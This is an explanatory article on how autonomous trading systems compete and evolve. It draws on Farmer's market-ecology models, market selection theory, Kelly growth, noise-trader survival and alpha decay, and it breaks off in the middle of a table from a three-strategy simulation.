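# Competition and evolution among autonomous trading systems

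## What does it mean for trading algorithms to evolve?

A trading algorithm is a computer program that determines at least one feature of an order to buy or sell a financial asset, such as its timing, price or size. Some only carry out a decision that a person has already made. An autonomous trading system chooses and sends orders without human approval of each one, whether programmers fixed its rules or the system learned them from data. Many such systems trade in the same markets and compete for the same profits. Firms give more capital to the systems that make money, copy and refine them, and withdraw those that lose money. The remaining systems then trade against rivals that have been selected and refined in the same way.

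Economics and biology shared ideas long before computers traded. Charles Darwin cited the economists Thomas Malthus and Adam Smith as inspirations, as Farmer and Lo note in *Frontiers of finance*, a review of evolutionary ideas about markets. Competition among trading algorithms clearly resembles natural selection, but how closely depends on what varies in a market, how one algorithm comes to resemble an earlier one, and what selects among them.

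### The order book and the programs that use it

Most stock and futures exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. A limit order is an offer to trade only at a stated price or better, and it stays in the book until someone accepts it. A market order is a request to trade immediately at the best price available. Suppose the highest price anyone in the book will pay for a share (the bid) is $10.00, and the lowest price at which anyone will sell (the ask) is $10.02. The two-cent difference is the bid-ask spread. If only 300 shares are on sale at $10.02, a trader who sends a market order to buy 500 pays more for the last 200 and leaves a higher ask behind, a price change known as the order's market impact.

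Market makers are firms that post a bid and an ask at the same time, hoping to earn the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the ask. They supply liquidity, the ease with which others can trade without moving the price much. They also risk losing money when the price moves against them. If the spread is two cents, a market maker that buys at $10.00 and can resell only at $9.90 loses five times the spread.

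The physicist J. Doyne Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, reduces all this to one rule, in which a market maker shifts the price according to the net order from everybody else:

log P(t+1) − log P(t) = ω / λ

Here P is the price, ω is the net order (purchases minus sales) and λ is the liquidity. A net purchase equal to 1% of λ raises the price by about 1%. Farmer sets the spread to zero and offers the rule only as an approximation, but it captures the basis of the ecological view of markets, which is that every strategy acts on a price that the other strategies have just moved.

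The programs in this market have different purposes. An execution algorithm takes a large order from a person, say to buy a million shares by the close, and splits it into small pieces to limit market impact. A market-making algorithm posts a bid and an ask and keeps revising both. Arbitrage algorithms look for the same asset, or two close substitutes, at different prices, then buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one. Statistical prediction algorithms use past prices, news or other data to estimate where a price is heading, and may hold a position for seconds or months.

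Other familiar labels can apply to systems with different purposes. "High-frequency trading" refers to fast trading, with very short holding periods, large numbers of orders, and heavy spending to reduce latency, the delay between an event and the trader's response reaching the market. A high-frequency firm may be making markets, running arbitrage or both. In "reinforcement learning", a program develops its own rules by learning through trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may widen its quotes in volatile markets without being programmed to do so. In an LLM agent, a large language model reads information such as news or company filings and chooses actions, which can include trades.

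### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection requires individuals that differ, descendants that resemble their ancestors, and differences that affect how many descendants each leaves. None of these requires genes, and trading has a version of all three.

New variants appear when a programmer writes new code, changes a setting, or retrains a model on last month's data. Many firms also use software to search for candidates. Inheritance is mostly copying, as when a firm uses a program that worked for German shares to trade French ones, or builds version 12 from version 11. Staff who change firms remember designs, so an algorithm can have descendants at a company that never had its code.

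Selection, in trading, is the process by which some strategies gain capital or copies and others lose them, according to their results. A strategy here means the decision logic by which one or more algorithms pursue a trading objective. Farmer gives selection an exact form:

c(t+1) = c(t) + a·g(t) + γ

A strategy's capital in the next period is its current capital, c, plus the share, a, of its latest profit or loss, g, that its owner reinvests, plus any outside money, γ. With no outside money, a strategy with $10 million that earns $500,000 and reinvests 80% of it has $10.4 million in the next period. If it loses $500,000 instead, the same rule leaves it with $9.6 million. This counts as selection even if no program dies or reproduces, because the capital behind a strategy can shrink until its trades no longer matter.

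When Farmer combines this rule with the price rule, he obtains the generalized Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations that compete, prey on one another or benefit from one another's presence. That result gives his analogy its mathematical content. The main correspondences are these:

| In an ecosystem | In a market |
|---|---|
| Species | Trading strategy |
| Individual organism | Trader |
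| Genotype | The strategy's decision rule |
| Phenotype | The buying and selling it produces |
| Population | Capital |
| Niche | A possible flow of money |
| Plants | Strategies that serve some purpose other than profit |
| Animals | Speculators |
| Selection | Capital allocation |
| Mutation and recombination | Creation of new strategies |

Farmer treats the pairings of species with strategy and population with capital as solid, and includes some of the other rows to provoke thought. The comparison with plants is one of these, but it is still useful. An importer who needs euros to pay a supplier will keep buying them even at a slightly bad price, and that steady inflow of money can sustain speculators who would otherwise have only one another to trade with.

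Farmer also borrows a test from population genetics for whether a new strategy can enter a market. The strategy starts with so little capital that it barely affects prices. If it makes a profit, its capital grows and it "invades". Farmer tries this on a market full of simple value investors, who buy when the price is below their estimate of the asset's worth and sell when it is above. In his model, their orders partly reverse each price move at the next step, and part of that reversal then reverses in turn. If α is the value investors' capital relative to liquidity, the correlation between one return and the next is −α, and the correlation between returns two steps apart is α². A trend follower buys after a rise, but it needs a step to see the rise and take a position, so its profit depends on the two-step correlation. Because the value investors make that correlation positive, they create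 a niche that the trend follower invades.

The same trend strategy loses money when it tries to enter a market already full of traders using it. This is a simple case of density dependence, in which a strategy's return depends on how much capital follows it and its rivals. Farmer and Lo conclude more broadly that a new strategy can change the profits of older ones and sometimes drive them extinct.

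Very different strategies can also succeed at the same time. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008) describe their own hedge funds in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*. Geanakoplos traded mortgage-backed securities using a modified version of standard equilibrium theory, which assumes that traders are rational and that prices balance supply and demand. Farmer took close to the opposite approach, trading stocks on historical price patterns. They call both strategies highly successful. This is their own account and includes no figures, but it fits a market with many niches better than one where a single method works best everywhere.

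### One algorithm, three levels of selection

Selection acts on trading algorithms at several levels, and an invented example shows how much they differ. Suppose a firm builds a market-making algorithm called Kestrel for a single stock. Kestrel posts its bid and ask at equal distances from the mid-price, and lowers both when it holds too many shares, so that it sells more and buys less. Its two settings are the distance of its quotes from the mid-price and the largest inventory it may hold.

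The engineers choose 20 values for each setting and run all 400 combinations through a backtest, a trial on past market data, covering the last two years. They rank the results by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return, and keep the best four. They discard the other 396 versions before any of them sends a live order. The selection depends on a historical record and a scoring rule. The record cannot react to Kestrel's quotes as live competitors would, and a version that happens to fit chance events in those two years scores as well as one that is good at making markets.

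The four survivors then trade with $1 million each and compete with the firm's other strategies. After three months, two have lost money, one has earned $40,000 and one $60,000. The risk committee keeps the version that earned $40,000 because the more profitable one tends to lose on the same days as an arbitrage strategy the firm already owns, so adding it would make the firm's bad days worse. The committee raises the chosen version's capital to $10 million, taking part of it from the arbitrage strategy. Selection within a firm favors versions that fit well with its existing strategies, and that fit depends as much on those strategies as on Kestrel.

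Among firms, Kestrel's survival depends partly on things other than its code. Rivals may quote closer to the middle of the market and take its customers. Its owner may pay more for data or have a slower connection. Suppose the firm's bond desk then loses $30 million, investors withdraw their money and the firm closes. Kestrel shuts down too, even though it is still profitable. If its lead engineer then writes a very similar program for a competitor, the design survives both the original program and the firm.

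A trait that helps at one level can do harm at another. If prices in the two test years always recovered after a fall, the version with the largest inventory limit will look best in the backtest because it bought the most shares on the way down. Within the firm, that limit uses up a large share of the risk the committee will accept. If prices fell and did not recover, it could bankrupt the company. Selection also takes longer at some levels than at others. The backtest takes hours, the committee's review takes months, and the contest among firms takes years. Kestrel's lineage goes through most of its selection before it trades against a live competitor.

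### Where the analogy fails

Engineers design variants to solve problems they have noticed, whereas biological mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs. Farmer calls financial innovation Lamarckian for this reason, after the older theory that organisms pass on traits acquired in response to need. He presumes that directed problem-solving works much faster than random variation. Directed problem-solving also makes selection harder to detect. If the average spread quoted by market makers in a stock narrows over a year, the firms with wide quotes may have gone out of business, or the same firms may have changed their settings. Only the first is selection among firms, but the average spread looks the same in both cases.

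Different kinds of trading strategies can also share components freely. Kestrel's inventory rule could go into an arbitrage system, a currency system and a rival's market maker in the same week. Bacteria exchange genes across species too, but a horse cannot acquire a useful trait from a hawk. Farmer therefore expects strategies to blend into one another, with some clustering because specialists learn the same methods and share the same information. This makes "species" a less precise term in markets, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a modified algorithm is still the same strategy. The answer matters legally once rules require firms to test their strategies.

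Foresight is a bigger problem for the mathematics, because Farmer's capital equation assumes that owners reinvest blindly. Unlike a population of rabbits, a trader who understands market impact will stop adding capital once more of it would lower total profit, and Farmer says the equation then no longer applies. He adds from his own experience that even the best traders find this limit hard to estimate and can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so real behaviour is probably between blind growth and perfect restraint. Firms can also retire a strategy before it loses money, or build one to please the committee that will judge it.

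Finally, prices have no clear counterpart in biology. A modern exchange broadcasts each transaction to everyone almost at once, which links all the strategies more tightly than most species in a forest are linked. The analogy works best for explaining how capital moves among existing strategies, and much less well for explaining where new ones come from.

### How automated is trading, and how autonomous?

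The most direct recent evidence on autonomy is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey of the same name. These figures describe only the responding firms, not the whole sector. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so the increase is only a rough guide.

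According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms completed the full survey, which included the questions about AI agents. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that can initiate and execute actions with little human involvement when they do so. The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

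The 46% covers agents that execute any business process, not just trades. No more than 9% of the firms expected to let agents execute trades, even counting plans for the coming year. In a sample of 105, 9% is about nine firms and 2% is two. Some of the rest are insurers and other providers that may have little trading to hand over, which would lower the figure.

Other reports also describe firms as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times. A bank can follow that policy and still use an execution algorithm that chooses the price and timing of every trade it makes for clients. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*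 reports that about 30% of respondents used agentic AI and another 25% were running pilots. The uses included "some trading-related activities", which could mean anything from research notes to live orders.

Two trading agents built on the same supplier's model would share an ancestor even if their owners had no connection, and a single update could change both. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with such providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they do not show how many trading systems share a supplier's model.

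None of these numbers measures how automated trading is. A market-making program with fixed rules that sends thousands of orders a day without human approval is an autonomous trading system, but a firm would have little reason to report it as an AI agent. For automation in the broad sense, commentators often say that algorithms account for 60 to 70% of US equity volume. That range is best treated as an unverified estimate unless it comes with a dataset and a definition, because the counting method can change the result greatly. If a person's order for 100 shares fills against a market maker's program, counting trades with an algorithm on at least one side gives 100%, while counting the two sides separately gives 50%. Including execution algorithms also gives a far higher figure than counting only high-frequency firms.

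Farmer measures a strategy's population by its capital, so even a well-sourced figure for the algorithms' share of trading volume would not give their share of the population. A high-frequency program that buys and sells the same $1 million of stock fifty times in a day adds $100 million to the market's total purchases and sales, while a pension fund that holds $1 billion of the stock without trading adds nothing.

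## Does the market reward the best strategies?

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms and traders who decide badly, even if nobody in the market works out the best decision. In finance, it implies that traders with poor forecasts lose money to traders with better ones, until the better forecasters own nearly all the wealth and set the prices. Economists have since identified the conditions under which this holds, which involve much more than the quality of the forecasts.

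### Survival without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms that make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit, but when the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible results, and a firm cannot know beforehand which action will earn the most. In Alchian's account, it does not need to know. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned anything.

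In Alchian's account, firms survive by doing better than their actual rivals, so the survivors need not be the best possible firms. He also gave imitation a large role. Firms copy whatever successful rivals seem to have in common, and because they copy imperfectly, some innovate by accident.

In a 1953 essay on method in economics, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that businesses behave as if they had calculated how to maximize their expected returns, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. He argued that a business whose habits happen to produce that behaviour prospers and expands, while any other tends to lose resources and can keep going only with money from outside.

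*Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Lawrence Blume and David Easley's survey of the later research, points out that selection can only favour behaviours that somebody has tried. If every market maker in a stock quotes too wide a spread, the survivor will too. The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection in 1957, arguing that anyone who uses selection to justify assuming that firms maximize profit should model the selection itself. Blume and Easley later agreed. Which firms are most profitable depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have the capital, so the ranking of firms by profitability can keep changing and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

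### Reinvested wealth and the growth rule

Suppose that, in Farmer's capital equation, every strategy reinvests all its profits and receives no outside money. A strategy's share of the market's total capital then follows this rule:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) · (1 + r_i) / (1 + r̄)

Here x_i is the strategy's share, r_i is its return and r̄ is the average return, weighted by capital. This is a version of the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 and which is more familiar in continuous time:

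dx_i/dt = x_i · (π_i − π̄)

In this form, π_i is the growth rate of the strategy's capital and π̄ is the average growth rate. If two strategies start with half the capital each, and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 2%, the first holds 51.9% after one year and 68% after ten. The second strategy's share of the market shrinks even though it makes money every year.

When returns vary, the strategy with the highest average return may not build the most wealth. Consider a bet that gains 60% or loses 40% of the stake with equal chance. A trader who stakes everything each round has an average return of 10%. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, a loss of about 2% a round. A trader who stakes half and keeps the rest in cash gains 30% or loses 20%, so a win and a loss multiply wealth by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, a gain of about 2% a round. The table compares both traders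 with one who holds a safe asset paying 1% a round, each starting with $1.

| Plan | Average return per round | Typical growth per round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | +10% | −2% | $13,781 | $0.13 |
| Stake half | +5% | +2% | $131.50 | $7.11 |
| Safe asset | +1% | +1% | $2.70 | $2.70 |

The average of $13,781 comes from a few traders with extraordinary runs of wins. About 69% of the traders who stake everything have less than the dollar they started with after 100 rounds, and the median trader has about a twentieth of what the safe asset pays.

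The long-run winner is the strategy with the highest expected logarithm of growth:

G = E[log(1 + r)]

Logarithms turn multiplied returns into a sum, and the average of many terms settles near its expected value. So if the odds are fixed, the trader with the highest G almost certainly ends up with nearly all the wealth. The Kelly rule, named after John Kelly for his 1956 work, is to choose the stake with the highest G, which is about 42% in this bet. Any stake above 83% shrinks wealth in the long run. The example leaves out density dependence, because the odds stay the same however much the trader stakes.

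Maximizing growth also differs from doing the best for the owners. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that a firm maximizing the expected value of its dividends caps the earnings it retains, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm maximizing its chance of survival would follow a different rule.

### When accurate beliefs win

In a market, the odds are prices, and the traders' own bets move them. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that the growth rule still works when applied to each trader's share of total wealth. A trader who saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else, and divides investments in proportion to the true probabilities of the possible outcomes, eventually owns everything. Prices settle where they would be if nobody else were trading. However, a rational trader's preferences may lead to a portfolio that grows slowly, and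 someone following a rule that no rational person would choose can then take over the market.

Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, derives the replicator equation from this kind of market. He assumes that traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. A trader's new share of consumption is then the old share times the probability the trader gave to what happened, divided by the average of all traders' probabilities, weighted by their old shares. Suppose two traders start with equal shares, and one thinks a price rise has a 60% chance while the other thinks 40%. After one rise, the first trader has 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 60% of the total, and after a second rise about 69%. A statistician who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would have the same confidence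 in the first one, 60% after one rise and about 69% after two.

Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), found conditions under which traders with accurate beliefs win, whatever their attitudes to risk. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible future event, and the economy's total output must stay within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, if traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, those whose beliefs stay wrong vanish. This happens because each trader gives up consumption in futures they think are impossible in exchange for more in futures they think are likely, and in the long run only the futures that the accurate trader expected happen.

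The assumption of equal patience matters because a more patient trader can outgrow one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose Anna knows that a coin is fair, while Ben thinks heads has a 60% chance. If both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, Ben's consumption relative to Anna's rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails, so it shrinks by about 2% a round. Now suppose Anna values consumption in the next round at 95% of consumption today, while Ben values it at 98%. Ben saves more, and his relative consumption grows by about 1% a round despite his mistake. By the same logic, a firm that leaves all its profits in a mediocre algorithm can outgrow a firm that has a better one but pays most of its profits to its partners.

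Real markets are also incomplete, since no trading firm can insure against every way its model might fail. Blume and Easley describe how selection can then favor traders with mistaken beliefs. If some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price, rational traders may sensibly decide to spend more now and save less. Their low savings then cause them to vanish, and the optimists survive.

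Other work changes the conditions without overturning the basic result. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the hypothesis for complete markets with very different investors, but finds that investors' consumption habits affect their survival by changing how much risk they will bear. In Norman's example, beliefs help determine events, because whichever of two outcomes the market as a whole expects becomes the more likely one. A trader who gets ahead early therefore tends to be proved right and usually dominates. If the first outcome had been different, the other trader would usually have won.

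### How mistaken traders survive

Noise traders are people who trade on false beliefs as though they were information. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary. In the model, they take excessive risk and consume more than rational investors, yet they are almost certain to end up with a high share of total wealth.

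The growth rule helps explain how a mistake like this can make a trader richer. Suppose one trader understands the odds in the bet above but dislikes risk, so she stakes only 20%. Her wealth grows by about 1.5% a round. An overconfident trader who dislikes risk just as much underestimates the danger and stakes 40%, and his wealth grows by about 2.1% a round. He would regret his stake if he understood the bet, but he still ends up richer than she does.

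This result assumes that noise traders cannot affect prices, which Blume and Easley consider its main weakness. If overconfident traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might be able to exploit them. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, a companion paper by De Long and colleagues, lets noise traders affect prices. Their unpredictable beliefs create a risk that discourages rational traders from betting against them, and the noise traders earn higher expected returns for bearing that risk. But expected return does not determine survival, as the gambler who stakes everything shows, so the paper does not settle whether noise traders would survive.

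Irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their wealth has become negligible, as Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*. Friedman's argument implied that such traders lose their money and therefore cannot affect prices in the long run, but the second claim does not follow from the first. In later work, Kogan and colleagues trace the price impact to fluctuations in a group's share of consumption, which can be large even when the share is small. An algorithm whose capital is shrinking may therefore still affect prices.

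Good and bad traders may also need each other. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), Zhang applies the replicator equation to two types of trader, one disciplined and the other relying on emotion, rules of thumb or trends. The disciplined traders profit from the others' pricing errors. The others benefit in turn, because disciplined traders supply liquidity and keep prices closer to what assets are worth. If x is the disciplined share, the growth rates are:

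π_R = a + b(1 − x) − κ_R

π_N = c + dx − κ_N

R is the disciplined type and N is the other. The constants a and c are baseline returns, b and d measure how much each type gains from the other's presence, and κ_R and κ_N are the two types' costs. When b and d are positive and the difference in costs is moderate, the market settles at a mix of the two types from any starting point that includes both. With Zhang's example values (a = c = 1, b = 1, d = 0.6, κ_R = 0.4, κ_N = 0), disciplined traders eventually make up 37.5% of the market. Zhang treats algorithmic and AI-based trading mainly as a fall in κ_R. If κ_R fell to zero, the disciplined share would rise only to 62.5%, and the other traders would disappear only if their costs exceeded the disciplined traders' by at least 0.6.

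If the two types instead harm each other, so that b + d is negative, the mixture can become a tipping point, and whichever type starts above its threshold takes over. Zhang suggests that this could happen when many traders use similar data and models. His numbers are illustrative and his model has no explicit process for setting prices, so it shows that bad trading could persist but doesn't measure how much does.

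*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) describes another way irrational investors can outlast rational ones. In its model, all the rational investors work out the same best portfolio and buy it. They do better than everyone else until a rare event ruins that portfolio and they all fail. The irrational investors each put everything into one randomly chosen asset. Most do badly, but some survive any event. Selection can therefore favour a strategy for many years and then eliminate everyone who uses it.

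### Telling skill from luck

Most of these theorems concern the very long run, while trading firms make decisions after months or years. Over those periods luck can easily outweigh skill. Statisticians often measure the evidence with a t-statistic, which divides an average return by the uncertainty in that average. For a strategy with independent yearly returns, the expected value is roughly:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

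A t-statistic of 2 is a common threshold for taking a result seriously, since a strategy with no skill reaches it only about 2% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2 on average, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years. Even after that long, each strategy has only about an even chance of having passed the threshold.

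Suppose a firm runs 100 strategies, of which ten have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and ninety have no skill. After three years it keeps every strategy that has beaten the risk-free rate. About eight of the skilled strategies pass, but so do about 45 of the others, so only 15% of the survivors have any skill. Choosing between two good strategies is even harder. If both have a volatility of 10% a year, and one earns 5% above the risk-free rate while the other earns 3%, the difference between them takes about 200 years of independent returns to reach a t-statistic of 2.

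Alchian anticipated the problem with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the two players are even again. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs remain after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that a company's long life is no evidence of skill unless one knows how many companies started, and the size, risk and frequency of their bets. The best of Kestrel's 400 backtests could likewise have come first by luck.

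Fast trading algorithms have an advantage because trading more often produces evidence of profitability sooner. If each trade has an expected profit equal to 1% of its standard deviation, and the trades are independent, a firm needs about 40,000 trades to reach a t-statistic of 2. That takes 16 years at ten trades a day and 250 trading days a year, but only 40 days at 1,000 trades a day. Recording the same trades more often would not help, because only additional independent trades add evidence.

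Trades are rarely independent, though. A market maker that buys a thousand times during one market fall has made something closer to a single large bet than to a thousand separate ones. Its small daily profits can also be poor evidence of how it will perform in a future crisis. Selection for skill should still be much faster among high-frequency strategies than among those that hold positions for months, at least for skill in ordinary conditions.

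### Outside capital, fees and short records

Few strategies are funded only by their own profits. In *Towards Evology*, a simulation of the US stock market, Vié and Farmer (2023) let money flow into and out of funds according to their performance, based on earlier research that found a linear, positive relationship between mutual funds' excess returns and the money investors put in. Outside money therefore strengthens selection on luck as well as skill. A lucky fund receives more capital than its profits could have supplied, and a skilled but unlucky one may close before its skill shows in its returns.

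*Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets* (2018) sets this problem aside by assuming perfect information. Its simulation removes unprofitable traders at random, with the least profitable most likely to go, and replaces them with new ones that resemble the survivors. The paper acknowledges that in real markets one side often has information that the other lacks. For example, an investor who sees only a fund's monthly returns cannot easily tell what risks the fund took.

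Fees add another distortion. Many hedge funds charge a percentage of the money they manage plus a share of any profit, often around 20% of it. Suppose a manager with $100 million can take the bet from earlier in this section. If he stakes everything, he has a 50% chance of making $60 million and collecting a $12 million fee on the profit, so his expected fee is $6 million. Staking half would reduce it to $3 million, and the safe asset would earn him $200,000. Because he shares his investors' gains but not their losses, his expected fee is highest when he stakes everything, even though that shrinks their wealth in the long run. Many funds make managers recover past losses before charging the fee on profits again, which reduces the incentive, but a manager who has lost too much can close the fund and start another.

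Short evaluation periods favour strategies that earn small, steady gains but carry a risk of rare, large losses. Selling insurance against a market crash is a typical example. Suppose such a strategy gains 1% in most months but has a 1% chance each month of losing 80%. Its average return is positive, at about 0.2% a month, but its expected logarithmic growth is negative, so wealth invested in it shrinks by about 0.6% a month in the long run. It has a 70% chance of getting through a three-year review without a loss, but only a 30% chance of lasting ten years. A strategy that survives the three years has gained 43% with no visible variation, so its measured Sharpe ratio is higher than that of almost any competitor without a similar hidden risk.

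A committee that looks only at the record will give this strategy more money. Copying the strategy across several markets adds less safety than it appears to if a single crash would hit them all. A firm can protect itself by asking how a strategy makes money and what would make it lose, instead of relying on its smooth returns. Firms that trade their own capital avoid the problem of outside investors, but they can recreate it by paying traders annual bonuses on profits that may later disappear.

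### The adaptive markets hypothesis

The usual benchmark for judging market competition is the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can profit by trading on it. Farmer and Lo pointed out that nobody can test this hypothesis by itself. A test must also assume something about investors' preferences and information, and if the test fails, those assumptions may be wrong instead. They suggested comparing how efficient different markets are, as engineers compare heat engines by the fraction of energy they turn into useful work, without expecting any engine to reach 100%.

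Andrew Lo proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis in 2004. In this view, traders use rules of thumb learned by trial and error, and competition removes the rules that lose money. The surviving rules suit the conditions in which they developed. When those conditions change, the same rules can start losing money, and the people who follow them can look irrational. Markets can become more or less efficient, depending on who is competing and how much profit is available. Zhang describes the hypothesis as a way to reconcile efficient markets with people's mistakes.

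Simulations give some support to this view. Farmer and Lo report that markets tend to become more efficient as strategies evolve, but that profitable patterns take a long time to disappear. Traders can earn substantial profits in the meantime, and new patterns may appear.

One objection to the hypothesis is that it predicts too little. If a profitable pattern disappears, the explanation is that traders have adapted. If it lasts for ten years, they are adapting slowly, and if it comes back, conditions have changed. Being able to explain all three results after the fact doesn't much help someone decide today whether to keep a strategy. The hypothesis also shares a weakness that Farmer and Lo identified in the efficient markets hypothesis, because testing it requires further assumptions about how quickly traders learn and what counts as a change in conditions.

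The objection is weaker against specific models built on the same idea, because their predictions could turn out to be false. Zhang's model gives an exact cost advantage at which undisciplined traders disappear, and Farmer's invasion test predicts which strategies can enter a given market. To test these predictions, researchers would first have to measure how strongly traders affect one another's returns. Zhang leaves the comparison with data to future work.

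## Why do profitable strategies stop working?

Alpha is the return a strategy earns beyond what investors would expect for its risk, and alpha decay is the fall in that return over time. A strategy's returns can fall because competitors copy it, because the traders on the other side of its trades change their behaviour, because the market around it changes, or because its apparent alpha was a chance pattern in past data. All four causes look similar on a chart of profits. Copying has the simplest mechanism, because a strategy's trades use up the opportunity it exploits.

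### How capital uses up a return

When a strategy buys shares shortly before they rise, its own market impact leaves less of the rise to earn, and the loss grows as more money follows it. In an invented example of this density dependence, the strategy earns 12% a year on a very small investment, and its return falls by 2 percentage points for each $1 billion that all its users together put in:

return = 12% − 2% × (total capital in $ billions)

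At $6 billion the return is zero. An owner with no competitors would stop at $3 billion, where total profit peaks: the strategy earns 6%, or $180 million a year. Adding a fourth billion would cut the return to 4% and the profit to $160 million. The strategy's capacity, the amount of capital beyond which more money lowers total profit, is therefore $3 billion.

If several firms discover the strategy and each chooses the investment that is most profitable for itself, given what the others invest, the results are as follows:

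| Owners | Capital per owner | Total capital | Return | Profit per owner | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | $3 billion | 6% | $180 million | $180 million |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 3% | $45 million | $135 million |
| 9 | $0.6 billion | $5.4 billion | 1.2% | $7.2 million | $64.8 million |

If three firms each limited their investment to $1 billion, they would earn $60 million each instead of $45 million. But if one of them raised its investment to $2 billion, it would earn $80 million, because the other two would bear most of the damage. Farmer compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all end up worse off if everyone does. In his model of market impact, one trader who maximizes profit halves a predictable price pattern, and the pattern disappears completely only as the number of competing traders grows without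 limit.

Running costs stop new firms from entering before the return reaches zero. If each firm in the example spends $10 million a year on staff and data, seven firms can cover their costs but an eighth cannot, so the strategy keeps earning 1.5%. Mistakes can eliminate the return even without competition. If a sole owner overestimates the best size by a factor of two, it invests $6 billion and earns nothing.

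Trading on a pattern also shifts it earlier. If a share tends to rise on Tuesday, traders who know this buy on Monday, and part of the rise happens on Monday instead. In Farmer's model, traders who keep reinvesting until their profit is gone shift the whole rise to Monday, so anyone who can predict it on Friday can then profit from it. The capital needed to remove Tuesday's rise depends on how other traders react. Value investors tend to sell after Monday's rise, which helps to remove Tuesday's, while trend followers buy, which restores part of it. If trend followers' orders extend each price move by half at the next step, removing the pattern takes twice as much capital as it would if nobody reacted.

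That capital can take a long time to accumulate. Farmer calculates that a fund growing by 25% a year takes about ten years to grow tenfold, and so about 30 years to grow from $1 million to $1 billion. If it attracts enough outside money to double every year, the same growth still takes about ten years.

### A market of three strategies

The example gave no source for the 12%, but in a real market other traders' behaviour creates the opportunity, and their capital changes too. *How market ecology explains market malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2021) simulates a market in which three strategies create one another's opportunities.

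Their market has a bond that pays 1% a year and a stock whose dividends vary from day to day. A change in dividends makes a similar change slightly more likely soon afterwards. The value investors and trend followers use much the same rules as those in Farmer's model, and the value investors estimate the stock's worth from its past dividends. The noise traders represent non-professionals who trade mostly because they need cash or have cash to invest. Their orders are largely random, with a weak pull towards the stock's estimated value. A single fund represents each group.

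Each simulated day has the same steps. The stock pays its dividend, each fund works out how many shares it would want at every possible price, and the simulation finds the price at which total demand equals the fixed number of shares. Funds that held more of the stock gain more if the price has risen and lose more if it has fallen. A fund's wealth then changes according to

W(t+1) = (1 + f·π) · W(t)

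where π is its return and f is the reinvestment rate. When f is 1, the fund simply keeps its profits and losses. A higher value means that outside investors add money after gains and withdraw it after losses. Since orders grow with wealth, the day's winners have more influence on the next day's price.

To measure density dependence, Scholl and colleagues turned off reinvestment, held each fund's wealth constant and repeated the simulation for many different divisions of wealth. Over most of the range, each strategy earned the most when its share of the wealth was small. All three earned the same, about 2.05% a year, when noise traders had about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Buying and holding the stock earned 2%, so the market at this point was efficient in the loose sense that no strategy had a noticeable advantage in average return.

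The researchers then calculated a community matrix, a tool from ecology that records how a small increase in one population affects the growth of each of the others. Near the equal-return point it looks like this:

| Effect on the return of | More noise-trader wealth | More value-investor wealth | More trend-follower wealth |
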